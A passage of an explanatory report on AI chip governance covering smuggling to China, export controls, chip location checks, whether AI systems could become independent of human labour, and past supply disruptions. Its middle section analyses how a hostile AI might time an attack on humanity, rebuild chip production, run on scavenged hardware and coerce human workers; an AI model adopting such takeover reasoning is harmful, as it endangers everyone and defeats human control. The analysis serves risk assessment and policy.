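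Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They listed alleged diversions and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, though they count some of the same chips and rely on some of the same news reports.

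The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists discover between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, so its estimate of the total varies about eightfold. Trade records suggest that a good deal goes unnoticed. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

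| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, for CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates aren't independent, since the second and third both build on the first.

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's. China therefore had roughly 9 per cent of the world's total, and would have had about 6 per cent without smuggling. That is very little for a country with many of the world's leading AI developers. Export controls surely explain part of the gap, but American companies have also spent far more, and the Chinese government itself discouraged purchases of the H20. Epoch AI's figures also leave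 out chips Chinese companies rented abroad.

A leak of 3 per cent of the world's computing power hardly matters if the controls are meant to keep a large lead over China, but it matters a great deal if they are meant to prevent anyone from training a forbidden model. Gathered in one place, 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days. They actually belong to many owners, and most are probably in clusters far too small for that. Even so, a safety regime like Barnett's would need much tighter control than the United States has managed so far.

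US-approved sales could have brought more chips to China than smuggling did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is almost twice the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

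### The pull of the market

Economists would expect the smuggling, because a ban on something people badly want works much like a tax. If Chinese buyers will pay far more than anyone else, somebody will find a way to supply them, and stricter enforcement will mainly raise the price. Governments would have to keep enforcing the ban indefinitely. Some critics of chip controls conclude that chips will go to whoever pays the most, regardless of the law.

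Prices in China fit the comparison with a tax. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware may sell for one and a half to two times the normal price. A tax of up to 100 per cent still matters, though. A company with $1 billion to spend gets half as many chips if it has to pay double, and it gets no support from the manufacturer. Sanctions on Russian oil have had a similar effect, in that Russia still sells its oil but for less than it otherwise could.

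Buyers also have less room to work around controls on chips than controls on oil. Many countries produce oil, so a buyer turned away by one can try another. TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, and it can sell everything it makes to customers who obey American law. Smugglers can divert some of that supply, but they can't create an alternative manufacturer.

The critics have a better point about renting. If a Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, the location of the chips hardly matters. The November rule is meant to close that gap, but it is too recent to judge. Critics also argue that the economic benefits of AI go to whoever uses it well, so who makes or owns the chips matters less than governments think. That may well be true of economic growth, but it doesn't weaken the safety argument, because a government that wants to stop a dangerous training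 run needs to control the computers that could perform it.

They also doubt the timing, since a new chip factory takes years to affect supply and very advanced AI might arrive sooner. This is a good objection to relying on new factories, but it is much weaker against rules on sales, because if computing power keeps doubling every nine months, half of the chips that will exist nine months from now are still unsold.

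### Checking where the chips are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on abilities they don't provide, such as detecting when a chip has moved on to a third country. One way to detect this is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server, using a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. The chip can't seem nearer than it is, though a slow connection can make it seem further away.

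Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and non-invasive, and think exporters could introduce it within about a year. It reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so they recommend combining it with inspections. They rate checks on export documents as the least effective location method because people can forge the documents. Inspections are better but expensive, and in the Super Micro case the accused allegedly deceived inspectors in person.

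Inspectors could also demand the return of a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be more likely to expose large diversions than small ones. If a buyer had secretly passed on 10 per cent of its chips, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. If the buyer had passed on only 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent.

Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act had not become law by 5 December. The same package includes the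 AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent.

The chip industry said in March that tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can report where processors are. That makes it difficult to call tracking infeasible, although software that works for honest customers may not stop determined smugglers.

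How well the law would work depends on details that it leaves open. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out that the March version gives the department up to a year to act and would accept "periodic" inspections instead of signals from the chip. Owners could prepare for these inspections if they knew when they were coming. Avellar and Grunewald also think that even the $450 million requested for the export agency for 2027 would be too little, and want private auditors to do much of the work. The Senate has also passed a bill to reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

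### The danger of abuse

A government that can stop a dangerous AI project by cutting off its chips can also stop a harmless one it dislikes. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and list concentration of power among the main risks of their proposals. Heim and colleagues add that regulators could become corrupt, that large companies could shape the rules in their favour, and that authoritarian governments could use such controls to entrench themselves. Monitoring could also expose trade secrets and personal data.

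The American controls already give reasons for concern. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the government agreed to the H200 sales. Lau and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to another department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and it blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026. None of this proves corruption, but officials who can approve or block billions of dollars in sales will attract this sort of pressure.

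Export law can also suddenly affect ordinary users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required the developer of the Mythos and Fable models to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The letter concerned software, but a similar order to chip makers or operators could affect many AI companies at once.

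As safeguards, Sastry and colleagues propose that governments leave small-scale computing alone, collect as little private information as possible, and save advance restrictions for harms too severe to put right afterwards. Governments should also review the thresholds regularly and allow appeals to the courts. A start switch shared by several parties would help too, since no official could use it alone.

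Some lawmakers want a check of this kind on export licences. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and publicly agreed with a post complaining that it would constrain the president. The White House was likely to object, because such a safeguard is meant to limit one official's discretion.

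American courts and elections give people in other countries less protection. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into three tiers and given 18 close allies preferential treatment. The other governments had no vote on where they were placed. They weren't powerless, though, as American partners and the chip industry both protested before the US government decided not to enforce the rule.

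## The case that it keeps AI systems dependent on people

Governments can influence AI companies through the chip factories because the companies depend on those factories. AI systems depend on them too, and for now people are needed to run the factories and the power plants and mines that supply them. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring, reasoning that even an AI system hostile to humanity would have to keep people alive.

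### Why killing everyone might be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, warned that losing a conflict with a far more intelligent system could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, responded in the post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to reshape the world.) The group accepted that humans could lose such a conflict but pointed out that both sides can lose.

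Data centres run on electricity, and people operate the power plants, repair the grid and make the spare parts. Accelerators wear out within years, and replacing them takes the whole chip supply chain, including engineers who have never written down much of what they know. An AI system that killed all these people would lose its means of repair and eventually break down.

A sufficiently capable system might learn to do the work, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of its ability without practising. It adds that good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still can't do most skilled jobs. Practising would also be conspicuous, because a chip factory is much harder for a system to hide than its intentions.

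The argument applies only to a system with long-term goals, because any other system would have no reason to care whether it broke down. AI Impacts adds that a system without such goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, since people usually fear that an AI would do this to secure resources for later. It concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

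The main reply is that an AI system could attack before it was able to run a fab, if it was confident of learning how before its chips and supplies ran out. With people gone, it would have the world's accelerators, fuel and spare parts to itself, and most other demand for electricity would disappear.

Waiting is also risky for the system, because people might discover its plans or build a rival. Suppose it could become independent in five years but had a 40 per cent chance of being stopped first, so that waiting would succeed 60 per cent of the time. If an attack was equally likely to work now or later, attacking now would be the better choice only if the system had more than a 60 per cent chance of rebuilding afterwards. If the chance of being stopped were only 5 per cent, that threshold would rise to 95 per cent. Closer monitoring of AI would therefore weaken this restraint by making it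 riskier to wait, though it would also make an attack easier to prevent.

The system could also rebuild the chip industry in a much simpler form. Today's industry exists to make huge numbers of chips cheaply. Electron-beam machines are too slow for today's market, but 100 of them could write about 8,000 AI processors a year, which might be enough for a system with no competitors.

Meanwhile, an AI could run on scavenged chips and solar panels. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their rated power on average, so the server would need about 50 kilowatts of panels, enough to cover the roofs of roughly ten houses, plus batteries. This would help more if a capable AI needed only a few chips. Either way, something would have to collect the panels, build the electron-beam machines and repair whatever broke.

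### When AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, defined the point at which this dependence would end. Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the machines that make, power and maintain them, that could keep producing more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

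This is a demanding standard. The AI systems would have to maintain their power supply and buildings and also grow, which eventually means mining quartz, making wafers and building power stations. They would have to find new sources of materials as the easy ones ran out. The definition also depends on what people have handed over. An AI that could run a power plant wouldn't count if nobody had given it the robots to do so. Cotra expects this gap between what AI could run and what it has been given to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate whatever they could.

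Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She defended the ten-year forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

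Lee's main reason is that physical technology tends to spread slowly even after it works. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunch around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He also recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 per cent of situations, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

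Cotra bases her forecast partly on robots, but she can also imagine a superintelligent system directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might make today's chip factories unnecessary. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. There is little evidence either way, so they mostly debate humanoid robots.

### Hands and brains

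Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee puts more emphasis on the body, especially the hand. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so robots can't learn from that information. Others reply that different sensors might work, just as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras.

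Google DeepMind has since put a humanoid robot to work in real factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model that controls it, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins at two Mercedes-Benz plants and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

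Most other tests are harder because they cover many tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether nine general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) includes results from real robots. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test of whole jobs such as preparing a drink in a café.

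| Test, November 2026 | Robot | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz | Real humanoid | 96% success |
| Artificial Analysis' ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 attempts |
| Hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, reported by Playground | Real robots | About 1 in 10 tasks |
| Robots' Last Exam, whole jobs | Simulated two-armed robot | 0 of 16 jobs |
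| The same 16 jobs | Free-floating grippers | 5 of 16 jobs |

Artificial Analysis' results support Lee on the difficulty of handling objects. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But they got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts and never ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong notes that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

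Part of the problem is the robot, which has only three fingers on each hand. Robots' Last Exam gives a rough idea of how much the body matters. The same model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed five jobs with grippers that could move freely through the air but none with a simulated robot's arms. The arms might be physically too limited for the work, or the model might be bad at controlling them.

Long jobs are also hard because every step has to succeed. In a separate part of Robots' Last Exam, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 single steps, or 57.5 per cent. At that rate, it would complete five steps in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.575⁵) and ten about 0.4 per cent of the time. To finish a ten-step job 90 per cent of the time, it would have to complete each step about 99 per cent of the time.

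Cotra's view that software is the main problem has good support too. On Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1 out of 100, including credit for partial success. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 71.0 with the same simulated body. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve, which had GPT-6 Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. Better control software raised its success rate from five out of ten attempts to ten out of ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four.

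Playground calculates the odds that the best system will outscore π0, the leading robot model of October 2024, on the same test. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If that continued for a year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and the choice of tasks matters a lot. GPT-6 Astra briefly led an earlier RoboDojo ranking because it did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. It was poor at precise movements. Playground has since found rapid progress on precision as well.

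Robot hardware is also improving. The robot in DeepMind's trials can use a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent movements). Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that its training drew on touch data from 5,000 hours of handling objects. These advances weaken Brooks's objection but don't show that the data are as rich as human touch.

Even with a 96 per cent success rate, somebody has to deal with the failures. If the figure refers to single brackets, a robot that moves 1,000 a day leaves 40 in the wrong place. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Lee describes a similar problem at Waymo.

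### Repairs and numbers

Lee's second concern is durability. He says a typical prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. The November results provide little evidence about durability, because simulated robots never wear out and most real tests are short. Some faults take a long time to appear. According to Understanding Robots, Agility Robotics' older robots sometimes shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of place.

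Durability matters especially for self-sufficient AI because robots would have to repair each other:

share of robot labour spent on repairs = hours per repair ÷ working hours between breakdowns

Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and a human technician could fix it in five. If robots worked as fast as the technician, they would spend 5 per cent of their time repairing each other. But Robocurve's improved robot took four minutes to stand up three bottles, which a person can do in about ten seconds. At that speed, each repair would take 120 hours, so the robots would break down faster than they could fix each other. They would need to become much faster, much sturdier or, preferably, both.

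Speed may be the easier of the two to improve. In October, Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Robocurve saved much of that time by letting the model send several commands at once. But the model is still too large to run on board a robot, so robots that use it would also depend on a working data centre and network.

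A self-sufficient AI population would need many robots. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. So a ten-year timeline is possible if the doubling starts now and the robots last. Lee doesn't think it has started, because he doubts that today's humanoids are good enough to count.

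He also expects companies to prefer cheaper, specialised machines and to keep a person nearby for the 1 per cent of the work the machine can't do. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* says most manufacturing robots are still fixed in one place and repeat one task, though it predicts that workable humanoids aren't far off.

Lee's remaining 1 per cent could involve many people, because it is spread over so many places. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work of 30 million people, the rest would amount to 300,000 full-time jobs. But someone has to be able to reach each mine or broken cable, and if a million sites each needed a person on hand, the work would take at least a million people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, because general-purpose robots could handle most of the odd jobs.

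### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even with enough good robots, AI systems would have to know how to run the fabs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

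Scholars call this tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people have to learn it from each other or by doing the work.

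In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers that the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented" if design work stopped and the designers had no successors. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them, even with the old documents. The same could happen to advanced chips, though people trying to recover a lost process would know that it had worked.

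TSMC's factories abroad show how long it takes to move such knowledge even when the people who have it are still around. In 1996 the company decided to build its first American fab, WaferTech in Washington state, as a joint venture with three of its customers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had expected costs to be similar to those in Taiwan. Quoted in SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, he calls the early years chaos and "a series of ugly surprises".

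TSMC's Arizona fab went better after a delay. The company announced it in 2020 and planned to start full production in 2024, but delayed this until 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers. Trial production began in April 2024, and yields soon matched those of a TSMC plant in southern Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs*. By October, they were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese plants, according to remarks by the head of TSMC's American business reported in Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024).

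It therefore took about four years to get the fab running and about six more months to reproduce the yields. This was close to the best case, because TSMC already used the process in Taiwan and could draw on the people who ran it. Even Samsung and Intel, which have skilled engineers, have struggled to catch up with TSMC. An AI system without any such engineers would be worse off in this respect, however much it had read.

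An AI system could learn by experiment, but thinking faster would help only up to a point, because each wafer takes months to make. Ten full trials, each based on the results of the last, would take about three to four years. The system could save time by running many trials side by side, as chipmakers do now. Lee's estimate of decades may therefore be too long for a very capable system with working machines, but an estimate of a few months would be hard to believe.

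Cotra's main answer is that AI systems will probably have learned much of this before they need it. AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so there is a lot of money in training AI to do the work that holds up production. Lee isn't sure that automation would help much, since he assumes machines already do most of the routine work in a fab and people are there mainly for repairs and unusual problems. Collier points out that suppliers further up the chain may have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots, which could learn many jobs at once, to fill such gaps.

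AI could also make tacit knowledge much less of a barrier than it is for people. An engineer's skill stays with the engineer, but an AI system that learned to tune an etching machine would store the skill in its weights, which anyone could copy to another fab in minutes, even if no one could put the skill into words. Each job that chipmakers train AI to do would therefore permanently reduce how much AI systems depend on people, unless the chipmakers kept the trained models apart.

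### What dependence would protect

All of this makes it unlikely that AI systems could survive without people in the next year or two, unless they could run on scavenged hardware. It gives much less assurance that people would stay in charge. Cotra warns that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, and says developers shouldn't wait until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions.

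AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder for an AI to persuade or enslave all the workers it needed than to win over a small group, because the workers live all over the world and would all have to cooperate. But the chip industry already gets millions of people to cooperate by paying them. Miners and technicians don't have to know what the chips are for, let alone approve of it. An AI system that controlled enough companies or money could keep most workers in their jobs without persuading them, and could threaten the few who refused.

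The workers might not need much skill, either. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The AI would still need know-how, but it wouldn't need robots to do the physical work. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but he thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace the workers.

Dependence also wouldn't protect everyone. If AI systems needed 30 million workers, those workers would make up about 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Even if each worker needed ten other people for food, medical care and so on, the total would be only about 4 per cent. A hostile system would have reason to keep those people alive, but its dependence on them would be no reason to spare the rest.

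People whose work AI systems depend on could use that dependence to resist, though some would have more power than others. If the engineers at TSMC walked out, AI systems would stop getting new chips but could keep running for years on the ones they had. Power plant operators could shut down a data centre within hours, or once its backup generators ran out of fuel. In both cases, the workers would have to realise that something was wrong and act together before the system could replace them.

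Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people each part of the AI supply chain needs, from mines to power plants, and to track the total as it falls. She thinks the danger changes once the total reaches the thousands or hundreds, because a hostile AI could then operate with only a small group of coerced or willing people.

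## What past disruptions did to chip supply

People who fear that one disaster could cut off the supply of AI chips assume that chipmakers couldn't quickly replace the lost output. Chipmakers have a lot of experience with smaller losses. Since 1999, earthquakes, a pandemic, a hurricane and two wars have each interrupted part of the supply chain. Some of these events did not measurably reduce chip output, while one shortage affected carmakers for about two years.

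| Event | What failed | Output lost | Recovery | Main cushions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Power to the Hsinchu fabs | One to two weeks of production | About two weeks for most fabs | Stocks, chipmakers elsewhere |
| Japanese earthquake, 2011 | A quarter of silicon wafer production and a leading car-chip plant | Nearly three months at the car-chip plant | About six months for car chips | Stocks, other plants, customers' engineers |
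| Car-chip shortage, 2020–2022 | Carmakers' place in the queue, then several fabs | 7.7 million cars in 2021 (estimate) | About two years | Few, apart from Toyota's stocks |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of the neon purified for chipmaking | No reported fab closures | New suppliers filled most of the gap | Stocks, recycling, new producers |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Some of TSMC's production | NT$3 billion | Three days | Reinforced fabs, insurance |
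| Spruce Pine quartz mines, 2024 | Most of the world's purest quartz | No reported loss of chips | Two to three weeks | Stocks |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Wafers in TSMC's southern fabs | NT$5.3 billion | A few days | Reinforced fabs, insurance |
| Helium, 2026 | About a third of world supply | No reported loss of chips | Still incomplete | Spare capacity, storage, recycling, ability to pay |

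### Earthquakes in Taiwan

The magnitude 7.6 earthquake of 21 September 1999 is the only one of these events that stopped most of Taiwan's fabs at once. It killed about 2,400 people, mostly in the centre of the island. The fabs were in Hsinchu, roughly 100 kilometres to the north, and their buildings survived well. But the earthquake wrecked a substation and power lines that the whole north relied on. The fabs lost many of the wafers in their machines, and engineers had to check and realign the equipment before restarting it. Meanwhile, memory prices jumped, and some computer makers had to delay new laptops.

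The rest of the world suffered little, partly because Taiwan was less important to chip supply then. Intel and IBM made their own advanced processors, mainly in the United States, and most memory was made outside Taiwan. A similar power cut today would interrupt nearly all production of leading accelerators. Losing two weeks of production would be bearable, since that is only about 4 per cent of a year's output. The total damage would depend largely on how many half-finished wafers survived, because each one represents up to 20 weeks of work.

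Taiwan's fabs fared much better in the earthquake of 3 April 2024, the island's strongest since 1999. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its machines running again within ten hours, and all its fabs had recovered by the third day. It estimated its loss after insurance at NT$3 billion (about $90 million), which cut its gross margin for the quarter by about half a percentage point.

On 21 January 2025 a much weaker earthquake cost TSMC more than the one the year before. Its local magnitude was 6.4, against 7.2 for the earlier earthquake, so it released about a sixteenth as much energy. But it struck close to Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its 3nm and 5nm chips, and the company scrapped wafers at a loss of NT$5.3 billion. That was only 0.6 per cent of its revenue for the quarter. Engineers have evidently learned to protect fabs from moderate shaking and from large earthquakes some distance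 away. These losses are a poor guide to what a very large earthquake right beside the main clusters would cost, because none has struck there yet.

### How losses spread in Japan

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011 did more harm to chipmakers' suppliers and customers than to the makers of advanced chips. They closed plants, including a large one owned by Shin-Etsu, that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. They also interrupted production of a resin used in chip packaging, for which two Japanese firms had about 90 per cent of the market. Chipmakers relied on their stocks for several weeks while the plants restarted, and other wafer makers raised their output.

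The supply of car chips took longer to recover. Renesas, which made about 40 per cent of the world's microcontrollers for cars, lost the use of its plant at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Carmakers and other customers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help repair it. The plant resumed production in June, but supply didn't return to normal until about September. Toyota's output in Japan fell by almost 80 per cent in April, though the chip shortage was only one of several causes.

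The economists Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and Tahbaz-Salehi, in *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), measured how losses from the disaster spread between companies, using a credit agency's records of which Japanese firms bought from which. They compared firms outside the disaster area that had suppliers or customers inside it with similar firms that had none. Sales of the connected firms grew about 3 to 4 percentage points less over the following year. Firms two or more links away also suffered, though less. Using a model of the whole network, the economists estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points.

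These results confirm that losses spread as theories of supply networks predict, but they also suggest a limit to the damage. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 per cent of Japan's output, and most of their customers found ways to keep working. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), cited by Akimitsu, found that natural disasters hurt a supplier's customers most when its product is specific and hard to replace. Renesas's microcontrollers were hard to replace because each car's software and circuit boards were designed around a particular chip.

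### Cars without chips

The car-chip shortage began with a fall in demand, not damage to a factory. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, and foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics in demand during the pandemic. Car sales recovered within months, but by then carmakers had to wait behind those customers for chips.

Several accidents then made matters worse. A winter storm in February 2021 cut the power to chip plants in Texas, and Samsung's fab in Austin took about a month to recover. In March a fire closed part of the same Renesas plant that the 2011 earthquake had damaged, which took about three months to return to full production. Fabs elsewhere could do little to help because most were already running at over 90 per cent of capacity. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical chip buyer's stocks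 had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

AlixPartners, a consulting firm, estimated that the chip shortage would lead carmakers to make 7.7 million fewer cars in 2021 and lose $210 billion of sales. That is about $27,000 per car, often for lack of a chip that cost a few dollars. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost to the world economy in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

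Carmakers short of chips could easily have paid ten times as much for them, but money did not solve the shortage. Most car chips are made on older nodes, where foundries earn less and had added little capacity. Extra wafers also took months to process, and new designs took even longer to test.

After 2011, Toyota asked its suppliers to keep enough chips for two to six months, and in the first half of 2021 it lost much less production than its rivals. But the shortage lasted two years, longer than even these stocks could cover. In September 2021 Toyota too had to cut its planned output by 40 per cent, after the pandemic closed factories in South-East Asia.

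### Neon and quartz

Two more recent shocks hit materials with few suppliers but barely affected chip output. Older lithography machines still print most of the layers on a chip, and their lasers run on a gas mixture that is mainly neon. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two companies in Mariupol and Odesa purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both stopped work within weeks and neon prices rose many times over, but no chipmaker reported closing a fab for lack of neon.

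Chipmakers had prepared for this shortage because Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had driven up neon prices. They had built up stocks, found other suppliers and adjusted their lasers to use less gas. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* notes that South Korea responded to the new shortage by looking for more suppliers and producing such gases itself. By the autumn of 2022, SK Hynix was getting about 40 per cent of its neon from Korean producers.

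In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina where two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine most of the world's purest quartz. Wafer makers melt their silicon in crucibles made from this quartz, because ordinary quartz would contaminate the silicon. The storm did more harm to roads and power lines than to the mines, and both companies were producing again within about three weeks. Some news reports had warned of a global chip shortage, but The Quartz Corp said from the start that it was not worried about shortages, because it and its customers held stocks in several places.

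Quartz doesn't degrade and takes up little space, so a company can stockpile months of it. But a town with most of the world's supply is still a chokepoint, and a collapsed mine or ruined processing plant would have taken much longer to repair than a flooded road.

### Helium in 2026

The war in Iran was a much larger test. It cut off about a third of the world's helium, which Qatar separates from natural gas. In early March 2026 Qatar halted production because of Iranian attacks, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped it from shipping what it had left. *Helium under pressure*, an article from the Qatar Financial Centre, reports that missile strikes on 18 March then cut the country's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent.

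Many people expected fabs to run short of helium within weeks. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reported on 21 March that shortages would begin to be felt within a few weeks, and Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* made a similar forecast. In Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, the helium executive Cliff Cain called it "the black swan event" that the industry had always feared. One reason for alarm was that liquid helium keeps for only 35 to 40 days in its insulated shipping containers, according to Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium*. Taiwan also seemed badly exposed. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, calculated that in 2025 the island got nearly 88 per cent of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar, up from 46 per cent four years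 earlier.

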